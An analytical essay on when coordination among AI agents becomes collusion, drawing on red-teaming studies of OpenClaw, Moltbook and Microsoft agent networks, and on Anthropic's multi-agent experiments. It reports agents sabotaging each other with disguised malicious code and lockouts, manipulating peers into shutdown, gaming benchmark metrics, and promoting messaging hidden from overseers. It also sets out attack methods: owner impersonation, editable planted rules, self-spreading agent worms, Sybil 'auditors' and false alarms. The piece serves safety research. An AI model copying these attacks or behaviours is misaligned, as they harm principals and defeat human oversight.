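# When collective self-defense among AI agents shades into collusion

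## What protection, coordination and collusion mean among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. It may answer email, write and run code, or set prices in an online shop. The person or organisation it acts for and answers to is its principal. Agents increasingly work near other agents, sometimes because a developer put them on one team and sometimes only because they use the same website or code repository. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, calls such a group a multi-agent system and says its members can interact by sending each other messages or by changing something in an environment they share. For example, one agent can pass information to another by leaving a file in a common folder.

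Protective coordination means agents acting together to shield themselves, each other or their principals from a threat. For example, an agent that recognises a malicious message can warn the others, and they can all refuse to act on it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that, on a larger scale, cooperative AI systems could join forces to restrain others that seek power.

Collusion means agents acting together in a way that harms someone outside the group, for an end that their principals or the rules of the setting do not permit. It differs from protective coordination in its end and in whether that end is permitted, but in both, agents exchange information, agree on a response and carry it out together.

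The difference matters most for human oversight, which is people's ability to see what agents do and to correct or stop them. Agents can weaken oversight deliberately by coordinating against the overseer, but a group can also weaken it unintentionally. Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from members to groups. Agents that are each corrigible, meaning that they accept correction or shutdown by their principals, can form a group that is not. For example, if several agents have a standing arrangement to take over the work of any agent that someone switches off, the work continues even though each agent accepts its own shutdown.

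### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together. For example, two self-driving cars trying to clear the road for an ambulance might block it because one pulls left and the other pulls right. Conflict happens when agents whose objectives partly differ reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Fishing fleets that compete until the lake is empty are in conflict in this sense. Collusion is cooperation where people did not want any, as among sellers in a market.

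Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling each other. More capable agents may well make collusion worse, however, because the problem there is the gap between what the agents aim at and the outcome people want. Training agents to cooperate well reduces miscoordination and conflict, but it also gives them the skills to collude.

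This scheme has no separate category for protective coordination because it classifies failures, and protective coordination counts as a success. Whether cooperation is a success or collusion, defined as "unwanted cooperation", depends on whose wishes count, and economists and AI safety researchers answer that question differently.

### The economist's collusion and the safety researcher's

Economists' standard case of collusion is a group of rival sellers who keep prices above the competitive level through reward and punishment. High prices alone do not qualify, because they might come from a shortage or from sellers who have never tried charging less. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) traces the stricter meaning to the theory of repeated games, where a punishment scheme has two essential features. First, it prescribes a path, such as a high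 price, and punishes departures from it enough to make them unprofitable. Second, the threat is credible, because carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest when a departure occurs.

The simplest such scheme is the trigger strategy, which the economist James Friedman analysed in 1971: charge the high price until anyone undercuts it, then charge the competitive price for ever. Some invented numbers show how it works. Two sellers each earn 10 a week at the high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 16 for one week, after which both drop to the competitive price and earn 4. So the price cut gains 6 once and loses 6 in every later week. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller gives to next week's money relative to this week's. The later losses are then worth

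6δ + 6δ² + 6δ³ + … = 6δ / (1 − δ)

today, which exceeds the gain of 6 whenever δ is above one half. A seller more patient than that leaves the price alone. The threat is credible too: once the other seller has gone back to the competitive price for good, matching it is the best available reply.

Rivals collude tacitly when they coordinate only by watching and reacting to each other, without exchanging messages. They must still expect retaliation if they deviate, so *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) treats an agent's beliefs about its rival separately from the agent's own behavior.

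Safety researchers define collusion in relation to the people who built or deployed the agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it as secret collaboration between AI agents that circumvents the rules or intended objectives set by a system's designer and benefits the colluding agents at others' expense. The collaboration may be explicit or tacit, and it need not involve prices. For example, two agents that review each other's code would be colluding if they secretly agreed to approve each other's mistakes.

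The two notions of collusion differ most over loyalty. A pricing agent in a cartel may be serving its principal extremely well at the customers' expense, whereas in the safety researcher's typical case the agents have failed their principals. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call the problem between a human principal and a machine agent "vertical" coordination, and the problem between two or more principals "horizontal" coordination. A cartel has too much horizontal coordination, while code reviewers who cover for each other have broken vertical coordination. A definition that covers both cases therefore has to mention the rules of the setting as well as the principals' wishes, or it will exclude a pricing agent that obeys its principal perfectly.

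Rival sellers who collude are always tempted to undercut one another, so their arrangement falls apart without the threat of punishment. Agents with a shared objective don't have that temptation. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI collusion can arise among agents whose interests are complementary and which are "jointly misaligned". An investigator who looked for retaliation among several copies of one model working on the same task might find none and wrongly clear them of collusion.

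An economist who knows costs and demand can calculate the competitive price and compare the actual price with it, but a safety researcher has to compare the agents' conduct with what the designer intended, which the designer may never have written down in full. Where the objective is explicit, the comparison can be numerical. *Colosseum* (2026) uses regret, which measures how much worse an outcome is than the best one available under the assigned objective.

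Attempts to define collusion neutrally have run into problems. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2023 definition by Foxabbott and colleagues. The usual account of collusion has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues drop secrecy and intention, arguing that the harm is the same without them. Under their definition, a new joint policy is collusive relative to an old one if it raises every colluder's own payoff and leaves every victim worse off.

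Rose and colleagues object that nobody knows whether AI agents have coherent payoffs, and that payoffs are irrelevant anyway because outside parties, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. Their working definition requires communication within the group, followed by harmful actions consistent with it. The communication can pass through intermediaries, or the agents can simply observe each other's past actions. They would have preferred to require that the communication caused the harm, but checking this means rerunning events with a message removed, which an investigator often cannot do.

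A 2026 LessWrong post, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, makes a blunter objection to the payoff definition, which is that everyone thinks of themselves as the victim. If an AI agent tries to break into a data centre, and a monitoring system spots it and the human staff shut it down, the monitor and the staff have gained at the intruder's expense, so by that definition they colluded. One commenter replied that secrecy distinguishes collusion from cooperation. This is partly right, since agents weaker than their overseers would usually need to hide their collusion. But friends planning a surprise party also keep a secret, and a defender has good reason to keep a warning from the attacker, so secrecy towards one's own principal is a better sign of trouble than secrecy in general. Even so, agents can also collude openly when their principal isn't watching.

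### Five capacities that both kinds of coordination need

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues argued for building AI systems that are good at cooperating, but warned that the same skill can harm those outside the cooperating group or undermine competition that benefits everyone. Most of their examples involve humans, such as students who share answers in an exam and bidders who rig an auction, but they also cite work arguing that firms may collude more easily when they let AI set their prices, even without explicit communication. They hypothesize that large and widely spread gains in cooperative skill tend to do good overall, partly because gains in the power to coerce cancel out when all sides have them. Because this hypothesis depends on the gains being widely spread, it is less reassuring where agents get better at acting together and the people overseeing them do not.

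They group the relevant skills under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. For agents that face an attacker, five more specific capacities matter.

The agents must notice a common threat, which requires some ability to predict what another party will do and how it will affect their objective. The same ability lets them detect legitimate actions that threaten their objective, as when a cartel predicts that a seller is about to cut prices.

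To coordinate, AI agents must be able to exchange messages and understand them. They can use a channel if their principals have provided one. If not, they may communicate through file names or code comments, which then serve as an unsanctioned channel, one that their principals did not provide or approve. Honest defenders might use such a channel when an attacker has taken over the official one, but their overseers still lose track of what they communicate.

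The easiest capacity to overlook is knowing who is speaking. An impostor can attack an innocent party by issuing a false warning that turns the whole group against it. Dafoe and colleagues connect identity checks with reputation, since a record of past conduct is of little use if anyone can claim it as their own. A cartel also needs identity checks, to keep outsiders from posing as members.

The agents must also commit to a joint policy, because one agent's refusal achieves little if the attacker then tries another. Game theorists study this problem through the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The players can solve it by each committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. Rival sellers can use the same kind of commitment to keep to an agreed price.

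Finally, a group needs a way to enforce its policy on members who deviate from it. Some file-sharing networks slow down service to users who take files and share none. In Friedman's trigger strategy, the punishment is a price war. Dafoe and colleagues observe that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation, so sanctions within a group of agents are weak evidence about whether the group's aims are good or bad.

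### Three mail agents and one blocked sender

An invented case uses all five capacities. A company has three mail agents, one each for accounts, payroll and purchasing. Each can read incoming mail, draft replies and block a sender, and they share a noticeboard that staff can read. The accounts agent receives a message from an unfamiliar outside address. It asks for six months of payment records, including suppliers' bank details, and tells the recipient not to discuss the request with colleagues.

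The accounts agent posts a signed notice saying that an unknown sender has asked for payment records and wants the request kept secret. The notice tells the other agents not to reply and to block the address. The payroll agent checks the signature, finds the same request in its own inbox and posts that it will block the address if the other two do. The purchasing agent agrees. The three adopt a rule that any agent that answers the sender loses access to the noticeboard until a member of staff restores it. By ten o'clock the sender cannot reach any of them.

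In one version, the sender is a phisher, a fraudster posing as someone trustworthy to get the bank details and redirect payments, so the agents have protected their company.

In the other version, the sender is an auditor from an outside firm that the board hired to look for irregular payments. The auditor wrote unannounced and asked for discretion because someone in those departments might be involved. By shutting the auditor out, the agents have deprived the board of part of its oversight without the board knowing.

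The wording, signatures, rule and penalty on the noticeboard are the same in both versions, and the definitions can separate the two cases only by bringing in facts from outside the messages. Both versions involve enforcement, and neither is secret from the company, since staff could have read the noticeboard at any time. By the payoff formula, both count as collusion because the agents do better by their own objective of guarding the records and the sender does worse. The definition that Rose and colleagues use gives different answers for the two versions, but only because an outside party, here the board, judges that blocking an auditor is harmful.

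Defining collusion by the agents' intentions does not help someone who can see only the noticeboard. If the agents mistook the auditor for a fraudster, many people would call the episode a joint mistake and keep the word collusion for something worse. But agents that knew who the sender was, and blocked the address to hide irregular payments, could have posted exactly the same notices. Even to find out that the sender was an auditor, someone at the company would have to ask the board or call the audit firm.

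## Agents that warned each other about manipulation and malicious code

Something close to the invented case of the three mail agents happened in a laboratory in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of live agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where people set up private servers with separate channels. Each also kept its memory in text files, which it could rewrite and use to carry information between sessions. An agent's principal was its owner, the person who set it up and controlled its permissions.

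Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a server with their owner, Andy. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server with another owner, Chris.

The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They did not estimate how often agents failed or write up every failed attack. They also made the agents easier to attack than an ordinary user should. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in a revised text that they ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels. People started most of the agents' actions, so the few exchanges that nobody asked for stand out.

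### Doug's warning to Mira

Natalie Shapira, the study's first author, wrote to Doug and Mira separately and asked each to move a file. She had no authority over either agent. Doug refused and Mira complied. The agents learned of each other's answers only after Andy posted a routine reminder to check email and handle all replies. Both then summarized their recent work in a shared Discord channel and read each other's summaries.

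Doug responded to Mira's summary by warning that Shapira was "running the same pattern on both of us". She opened with a genuine conversation about research, asked the agent to list its files, and then asked it to move files to a particular folder and show what was there. Doug called this social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving access or information they should withhold.

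Mira replied that it had given the research context more weight than Doug had, and asked their owner, Andy, "Should I be more like Doug on filesystem requests?" It then admitted that it had become comfortable with small favours without noticing the pattern, and said it would stop complying with file requests from Shapira. The study records no answer from Andy.

This is one of the clearest recorded examples of protective coordination. The agents talked on their owner's server, where Andy could read every message, and Mira addressed Andy by name. The stricter rule also took nothing from Andy, because Shapira had no claim to the files.

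Even so, Mira changed its rule without waiting for the owner it had just consulted. Shapira and colleagues ask in their revised text whether agents should have this much influence over each other's policies, and whether an owner should have to approve such a change. A change towards caution does little damage, but if Mira had been the more persuasive agent, the same conversation could have ended with both agents moving files for strangers. Doug was right about the pattern, but Shapira, like the invented auditor, was running a legitimate test.

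It is unclear whether the new rule lasted. The revised text adds "(Kindof)" to the case's title because the researchers found no lasting entry about it in Mira's memory files. Without such an entry, an agent starting a new session may have no record of what it promised. Doug was not consistently cautious either. In other exchanges with Shapira, both agents did most of what she asked, including running commands and listing files.

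A single warning between two agents shows that an agent can warn another unprompted, but not how often agents stay silent or warn about harmless people. Doug and Mira ran on the same model for the same owner, so the choice of model cannot explain why one refused and the other complied. The difference might be due to their earlier conversations or to chance. Testing whether warnings make agents safer would require sending the same requests to many pairs, letting the agents talk to each other in only half of the pairs, and counting wrongful refusals as well as wrongful compliance.

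### Two agents that trusted the same account

Doug and Mira faced a harder problem when another researcher, Gabriele Sarti, emailed them from his own address and claimed to be Andy. He wrote that an impostor had stolen his credentials and now controlled his email and Discord accounts. He asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy" until he had recovered the accounts.

Both agents refused at once. Mira pointed to the urgency, the appeal to authority and the request to distrust a known contact, all of which are common in fraud. The agents compared notes on Discord, where one praised the other for also catching it and called this "good redundancy". They also asked the Andy on Discord, who replied, "I am still me, your creator," and both took that as proof.

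They had reached the right answer, since the email was a fake and the Discord account was genuine. But Shapira and colleagues point out that the check was circular. The email alleged that a thief controlled the Discord account, and a thief in control of it would have sent the same reassurance. A little probability makes the problem plain. The odds of a theft, after the reply, are

odds before the reply × P(reply if a thief has the account) / P(reply if Andy has it).

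As a hypothetical example, suppose the agents initially put the chance of theft at 5 per cent. A thief would be about as likely as Andy to confirm that all was well, so a confirmation would leave the chance at about 5 per cent. A phone call would be more informative. If a thief could pass for Andy on the phone only one time in ten, a successful call would lower the chance of theft to about half a per cent.

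The agents' agreement was weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose each agent misjudges one such email in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both misjudge the same email only one time in a hundred, so a second opinion is worth having, but if every mistake comes from trusting the same account, both are wrong one time in ten, as often as one agent alone. Doug and Mira shared an owner, a model and a source of trust, and neither questioned the other's reasoning. Mira listed a real theft among the possible explanations but did not pursue it.

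If a thief really had taken Andy's accounts, Andy would have had to write from an unfamiliar address, in a hurry, and ask the agents to distrust their usual contact. Every sign that gave the fraud away would have counted against him too. When Sarti offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, Doug declined, saying, "You're offering authentication methods you control." That is a sensible reply to a fraudster, who can choose a test he knows he will pass, but it leaves a locked-out owner with no way to prove his identity. The agents would have reassured each other and kept taking instructions from the thief, while rejecting messages from the one person entitled to correct them.

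This would be a joint mistake rather than collusion, and working together would make the agents more confident in it. More suspicion would not help, because the agents need evidence that a thief on Discord could not produce. Andy could have arranged a way to provide it beforehand, for instance by naming a colleague the agents could contact elsewhere, or by signing his messages with a key stored outside Discord.

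### Useful fixes and planted rules

The day before the warning, Doug had taught Mira how to download research papers, though in that case a researcher had prompted it to. Doug sent a command for fetching a PDF from the preprint server arXiv, but on Mira's machine the command returned a suspiciously small file, which was a CAPTCHA page, a test meant to keep bots out. Mira reported this and said its machine had no browser. Doug suggested asking Andy for the paper or trying another address on the same site, and explained how to install a browser. The other address worked.

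Mira could try each of these suggestions and discard the ones that failed. A rule about how to treat other people cannot be tested this way, as Ash's experience on the other server shows.

A researcher named Negev Taglicht persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for managing its Discord server. The text was on a GitHub page that Taglicht could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. Taglicht then added "holidays" with special rules. The rules for "Agents' Security Test Day" required Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and Ash sent Flux emails to try to make it do so. Taglicht also added a table of banned members and their alleged offences, such as violence and violations of privacy. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira.

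In the revised version of their study, Shapira and colleagues report that Ash refused the holiday instructions roughly half the time, although the first version gives the impression that Ash obeyed readily. After a refusal, Taglicht reworded the constitution, sometimes using Ash's stated objections as a guide, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Explaining refusals may make an agent easier to oversee, but the explanations also show a patient attacker what to change.

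Ash also sent Jarvis the link to the constitution and explained the document without being told to. This gave Jarvis access to instructions that an attacker could rewrite at any time. In the researchers' account, only Ash took harmful actions, so the case shows a planted rule reaching a second agent without leading it to act harmfully.

Doug's download tips and Ash's constitution travelled the same way, from one helpful agent to another that had no reason to distrust it. The vocabulary would not have helped an overseer tell them apart either, because Taglicht had presented his attack as a security test and a list of dangerous people. Uncomfortably, the attacker's rules also lasted longer. Mira's protective rule apparently never entered its memory files, whereas the attacker's constitution was in Ash's from the beginning.

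Doug's warning to Mira led the researchers to consider whether they could start a false warning as a further attack. They already knew how to impersonate an owner. When a stranger on Chris's server changed his display name to "Chris", Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to cooperate. The stranger then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted him as its owner.

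Using this trick, Shapira told Ash that someone called Haman Harasha, the name of the villain in the Book of Esther, was threatening Chris and all Jews. She asked Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and others, and within minutes other participants were asking Shapira about the urgent message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on a social network for agents, but a temporary suspension of its account interfered.

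In a separate test, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake "protocol" update that would have led other agents to send their identifiers to a stranger. The agent decoded the hidden instructions and refused. These are single trials under different conditions, so they cannot show which kind of false alarm works better. But the successful false alarm came from someone Ash had mistaken for its owner, and no amount of attention to a message's wording would have corrected that mistake.

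### Warnings about add-ons on Moltbook

The network Ash tried to use was Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents. It opened in January 2026, and 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. Many of them used add-ons called "skills". In the 404 Media article *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly described skills as packages of instructions that teach an agent to do specific things. Agents download skills from a shared library, and O'Reilly had shown that an attacker could use the library to reach the agents.

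*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a warning about that library that an agent account posted on 30 January, with the author's name removed. According to the post, someone called Rufio had scanned all 286 skills in the library and found one, posing as a weather tool, that read the file where an agent keeps its passwords and access keys and sent the contents to an outside website. The post called for signed skills, a list of the permissions each skill needs, and regular scans by agents, with the results published. It also proposed that every skill carry a record of who wrote, checked and vouched for it, modelled on the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet.

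The threat was real. *ClawdPwned*, a study of the OpenClaw skill repository, identified 49 skills as likely malicious, including one that collected credit card details. Moltbook's own skill had the kind of weakness that Taglicht exploited. Its instructions, printed in *Technical Report* (2026), tell an agent to download new copies of the skill's files from Moltbook's website and overwrite the old ones. Anyone who controlled those files could change what many agents did at their next check-in.

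*What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) sorted agents' software discussions on Moltbook by theme and found that security and trust was the largest, at 27.4 per cent. One post, in Spanish, offered a checklist for vetting a skill before installing it: which files it touches, where it sends data, what permissions it requests, who wrote it and how often it changes. The figure only counts discussions, though, and agents that discuss a checklist may never use it.

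There is little sign of joint action. Early in February, the Astral Codex Ten post *Moltbook* described an account called SamAltman that filled comment threads with messages meant to trick other agents into turning themselves off. A few agents noticed the spam and made vague proposals, but nothing effective came of them. In a separate case, Shapira sent Ash a made-up password in confidence and then asked it to delete the email, and Ash responded by wiping its own mail set-up. After Ash posted about this on Moltbook, an outside agent put it on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, as Shapira and colleagues learned from acquaintances. Ash had not stolen a password, though it had behaved badly towards Chris, whose mail system it broke.

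It is also hard to know whether an agent or a person wrote a given post. Agents post through a software interface, but Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* notes that owners can do anything from telling an agent to write whatever it likes to giving it a finished text. Comments arrived too quickly and in too great a number for people to have written them all, but a person could be behind any particularly striking one. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the agents as carrying out instructions that people set, though their exchanges then develop partly on their own. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that researchers at the security firm Wiz found an exposed database containing 1.5 million of the tokens that agents use to log in, along with private messages between agents. Someone who had copied a token could presumably have posted under that agent's name.

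These doubts matter most for the campaign that alarmed human readers. Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known accounts on Moltbook, promoted encrypted messaging between agents that would be secure against "humans watching the feed", while insisting that it did not want secrecy. The AI Times' *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (2026) says the same account wrote the warning about the weather skill. If that is right, one agent was both protecting its peers and helping them to hide, but the attribution rests on a minor news site and is too weak to support that conclusion.

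In the messaging campaign, the "humans watching the feed" included the agents' owners as well as strangers. Astral Codex Ten reports that Eudaemon_0's human user had built the messaging app, so that agent had its user's approval to use the channel. For an agent that joined without its owner's approval, the same app would be an unsanctioned channel. The blog suggests that Eudaemon_0 was excessively loyal to the app's maker, perhaps with some direct human control, rather than rebellious. If the maker did write or order the posts, the campaign was mostly advertising.

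## Agents that defended themselves against other agents

On Moltbook, outsiders could seldom tell who had written a warning or whether it had protected anyone. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes attacks on an internal platform that was easier to observe, where more than 100 agents each acted for a person. The agents ran on OpenAI models ranging from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They posted in a public forum, sent private messages, scheduled meetings, and paid and traded with one another. They also voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

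The agents had been conversing for weeks when the researchers attacked. The researchers were looking for failures that testing a single agent would not reveal, and they report four: propagation, invisibility, amplification and trust capture.

To test propagation, researchers sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game. It asked the agent to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the same instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used over 100 model calls at the expense of the agents' principals. Unlike ordinary computer worms, which copy themselves by exploiting software flaws, this one spread simply because agents did what a peer asked.

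Invisibility means that no single agent can see where an attack came from. One agent held sensitive details about its principal. The researchers told a second agent that it was the first one's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about its setup and report back. The second agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire rather than forwarding the message. Within five messages it had collected a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, all of which it passed on. The victim never received a message from the attacker, so reading its inbox more carefully would not have helped. An investigator would need a record of who told what to whom across the whole network. Microsoft Research recommends keeping such a record and limiting how often a message can pass between agents.

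Amplification comes closest to protective coordination, because it starts with a warning. The researchers got a reputable agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents made up supporting evidence, such as that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. Because agents with low scores lose their tools on this platform, such downvotes deter agents from doubting an accusation.

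Ash's false alarm about Haman Harasha had also reached many recipients quickly, but in this case the recipients added their own testimony. An agent that joined the thread late would have found dozens of apparent witnesses to an event that never happened.

### Three auditors who vouched for each other

Trust capture exploits an agent's habit of checking a rumour with someone else before acting on it. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names, using only the standard sign-up. Each agent wrote separately to the victim about the same invented audit, in different words and at staggered times. Each also named the other two as fellow auditors who could confirm it, so a victim that followed up with them was still asking the attacker.

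Security specialists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it threatens any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. On Moltbook, for example, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, roughly 88 agents each.

Many of the victims on Microsoft's platform complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with a report naming five of its real correspondents, summarising each conversation, and giving timestamps and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. These agents looked for confirmation, but a less diligent agent that ignored all three messages would have been safer.

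The confirmations proved nothing, because an impostor would have given them too. The reassurance from Andy's Discord account proved nothing to Doug and Mira for the same reason. Twenty more auditors would not have helped if the attacker had supplied them all.

A few agents saw this, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". The remedy is for the agent to choose the witness itself, ideally its own principal. None of the victims' principals knew that their agents had disclosed anything, and asking any one of them might have ended the attack. Refusing all auditors would also have worked here, but it would have shut out a real auditor too, as happened with the three mail agents.

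Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests how well Claude models notice a lying source. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports overlapped. One scout lied at a set rate. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out because false reports eventually contradicted honest ones. As the researchers raised the rate of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, held at about 85 per cent.

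That is progress, but on a different problem. Honest scouts had seen the same things as the lying scout, so their reports exposed its lie. The three auditors all lied and their stories matched, so an agent looking for contradictions would have found none.

Making agents more suspicious can also do harm, as another of Anthropic's tests shows. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong choice, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. These groups needed to believe a lone member with awkward information, like the agent that called the thread a witch hunt, whereas the listener with the scouts needed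 to disbelieve a lone member. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering agents' general trust fixes one failure and worsens the other.

### What a warning buys and what it costs

A few agents on Microsoft's platform began promoting security without being asked. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a generic line about protecting its principal's private data. Another published a privacy manifesto, which became one of the forum's most popular posts. Some agents then borrowed phrases from the manifesto to turn down attacks that had previously succeeded, and newcomers picked up the same norms before anyone had attacked them.

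Microsoft Research reports that this behaviour limited how far attacks spread, but gives no percentage of agents and no success rates from before and after the manifesto. The borrowed phrases are decent evidence that the manifesto influenced other agents, but weaker evidence that it protected them, since an agent might have refused anyway and just used a popular wording. The manifesto also spread much as the smear did, as a popular post that the voting system rewarded and other agents repeated.

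*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a warning in a controlled experiment, using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Once the agents had begun a normal research task, the researchers sent one of them a malicious message designed to make the laboratory's robot mix an explosive. They used twelve such messages, three times each, on five OpenAI models. The defence succeeded if no agent ordered the robot to mix the explosive.

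They compared two kinds of defence. The first was a safety instruction in every agent's system prompt. The second, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory at the start of the agent's history, in which it had safely handled an unrelated malicious request, such as to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address. Both came in a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, designed to produce protective coordination, in which it also alerts other agents to stop the spread.

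Without any defence, the laboratory survived 76.7 per cent of the runs. Passive vaccines raised this to 83.3 per cent, passive instructions to 87.2, active instructions to 87.8 and active vaccines to 90.0. Each figure comes from 180 runs, so active vaccines saved the laboratory only four more times than active instructions did, which could easily be luck. The difference was clearest with the weakest model, GPT-4o mini. With that model, the laboratory survived half the runs with no defence and half with a passive vaccine, which gave agents a memory of a refusal. It survived 86.1 per cent with an active vaccine, in which the remembered refusal was followed by a warning to colleagues.

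In a separate test, Peigné and colleagues sent odd but harmless requests to agents with a realistic message history. Over 5,400 trials, the defences, including vaccines, tended to make agents less cooperative. In some models, the researchers observed what they call a potential trade-off, in which the safest agents tended to be more suspicious and so refused more harmless requests.

Willingness to grant an odd request is a rough measure of cooperation, though, because a sensible colleague sometimes asks why. The test also did not measure whether the laboratory got its research done, and the models date from 2024. A vaccine works only because an agent trusts whatever it finds in its own memory, and that same trust let Taglicht steer Ash through a saved link.

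Newer models respond better to a plain warning. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea or carry out an action, and then to pass the message on. Agents talked in pairs, then lost the conversation and kept only their files. One file, SOUL.md, was loaded into the agent's system prompt. An agent with one of these messages in SOUL.md infected its next partner 55 per cent of the time.

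The researchers then added a short paragraph to the file. It told agents that such viruses exist, that they should refuse any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent, and that they should help stop the spread. Infections stopped after this change. An automated search then produced more than 150 new messages aimed at warned agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and none spread beyond the first agent. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its SOUL.md. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not need the warning. When the researchers planted a virus in its file, it deleted the text and alerted its partner, much as Doug had alerted Mira.

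The rule in that paragraph could in principle also block honest warnings, which often include a request to act and tell others, as a call to remove a password-stealing add-on would. Agents that refuse every message of this form are safe from viruses but poor at passing on warnings. A fair test of the rule would count the true alarms that agents suppressed as well as the infections they prevented.

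Agents can also use the language of defence while attacking. In a simulated coding team, some agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash were infected with a virus that promoted AI supremacy. One infected agent called an uninfected colleague a "Hostile Artifact", described its contributions as attacks, and proposed locking it out of the code. Someone who read only that message might have mistaken it for a response to a break-in.

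### Three agents and one codebase

All of these attacks involved someone who set out to deceive. Anthropic also studied a conflict in which no agent had bad intentions at the start. Its researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program's Python backend, the part that runs on a server, each in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The agents worked from separate virtual machines on the same server and did not know about each other at first. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each one for four hours.

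An agent in this position sees its work vanish and someone else's appear in its place. All the models quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, and they retaliated while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Each could have called this self-defence. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other two. It noted that this would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

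Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

The agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. In many of these episodes, they removed their malicious code, left apologies in the project's files, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had hidden.

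The 98 per cent figure somewhat overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 resolved the conflict. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force and then reversed the lockout, and these runs count as truces. Anthropic says that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly. The agents were also copies of one model, and copies may agree more easily than agents from rival companies. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so, as the commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes, the figure does not show how often such fights occur in real use.

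### Whether a truce is collusion

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared how well the program performed in each language, with the winner keeping the codebase. In one, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for.

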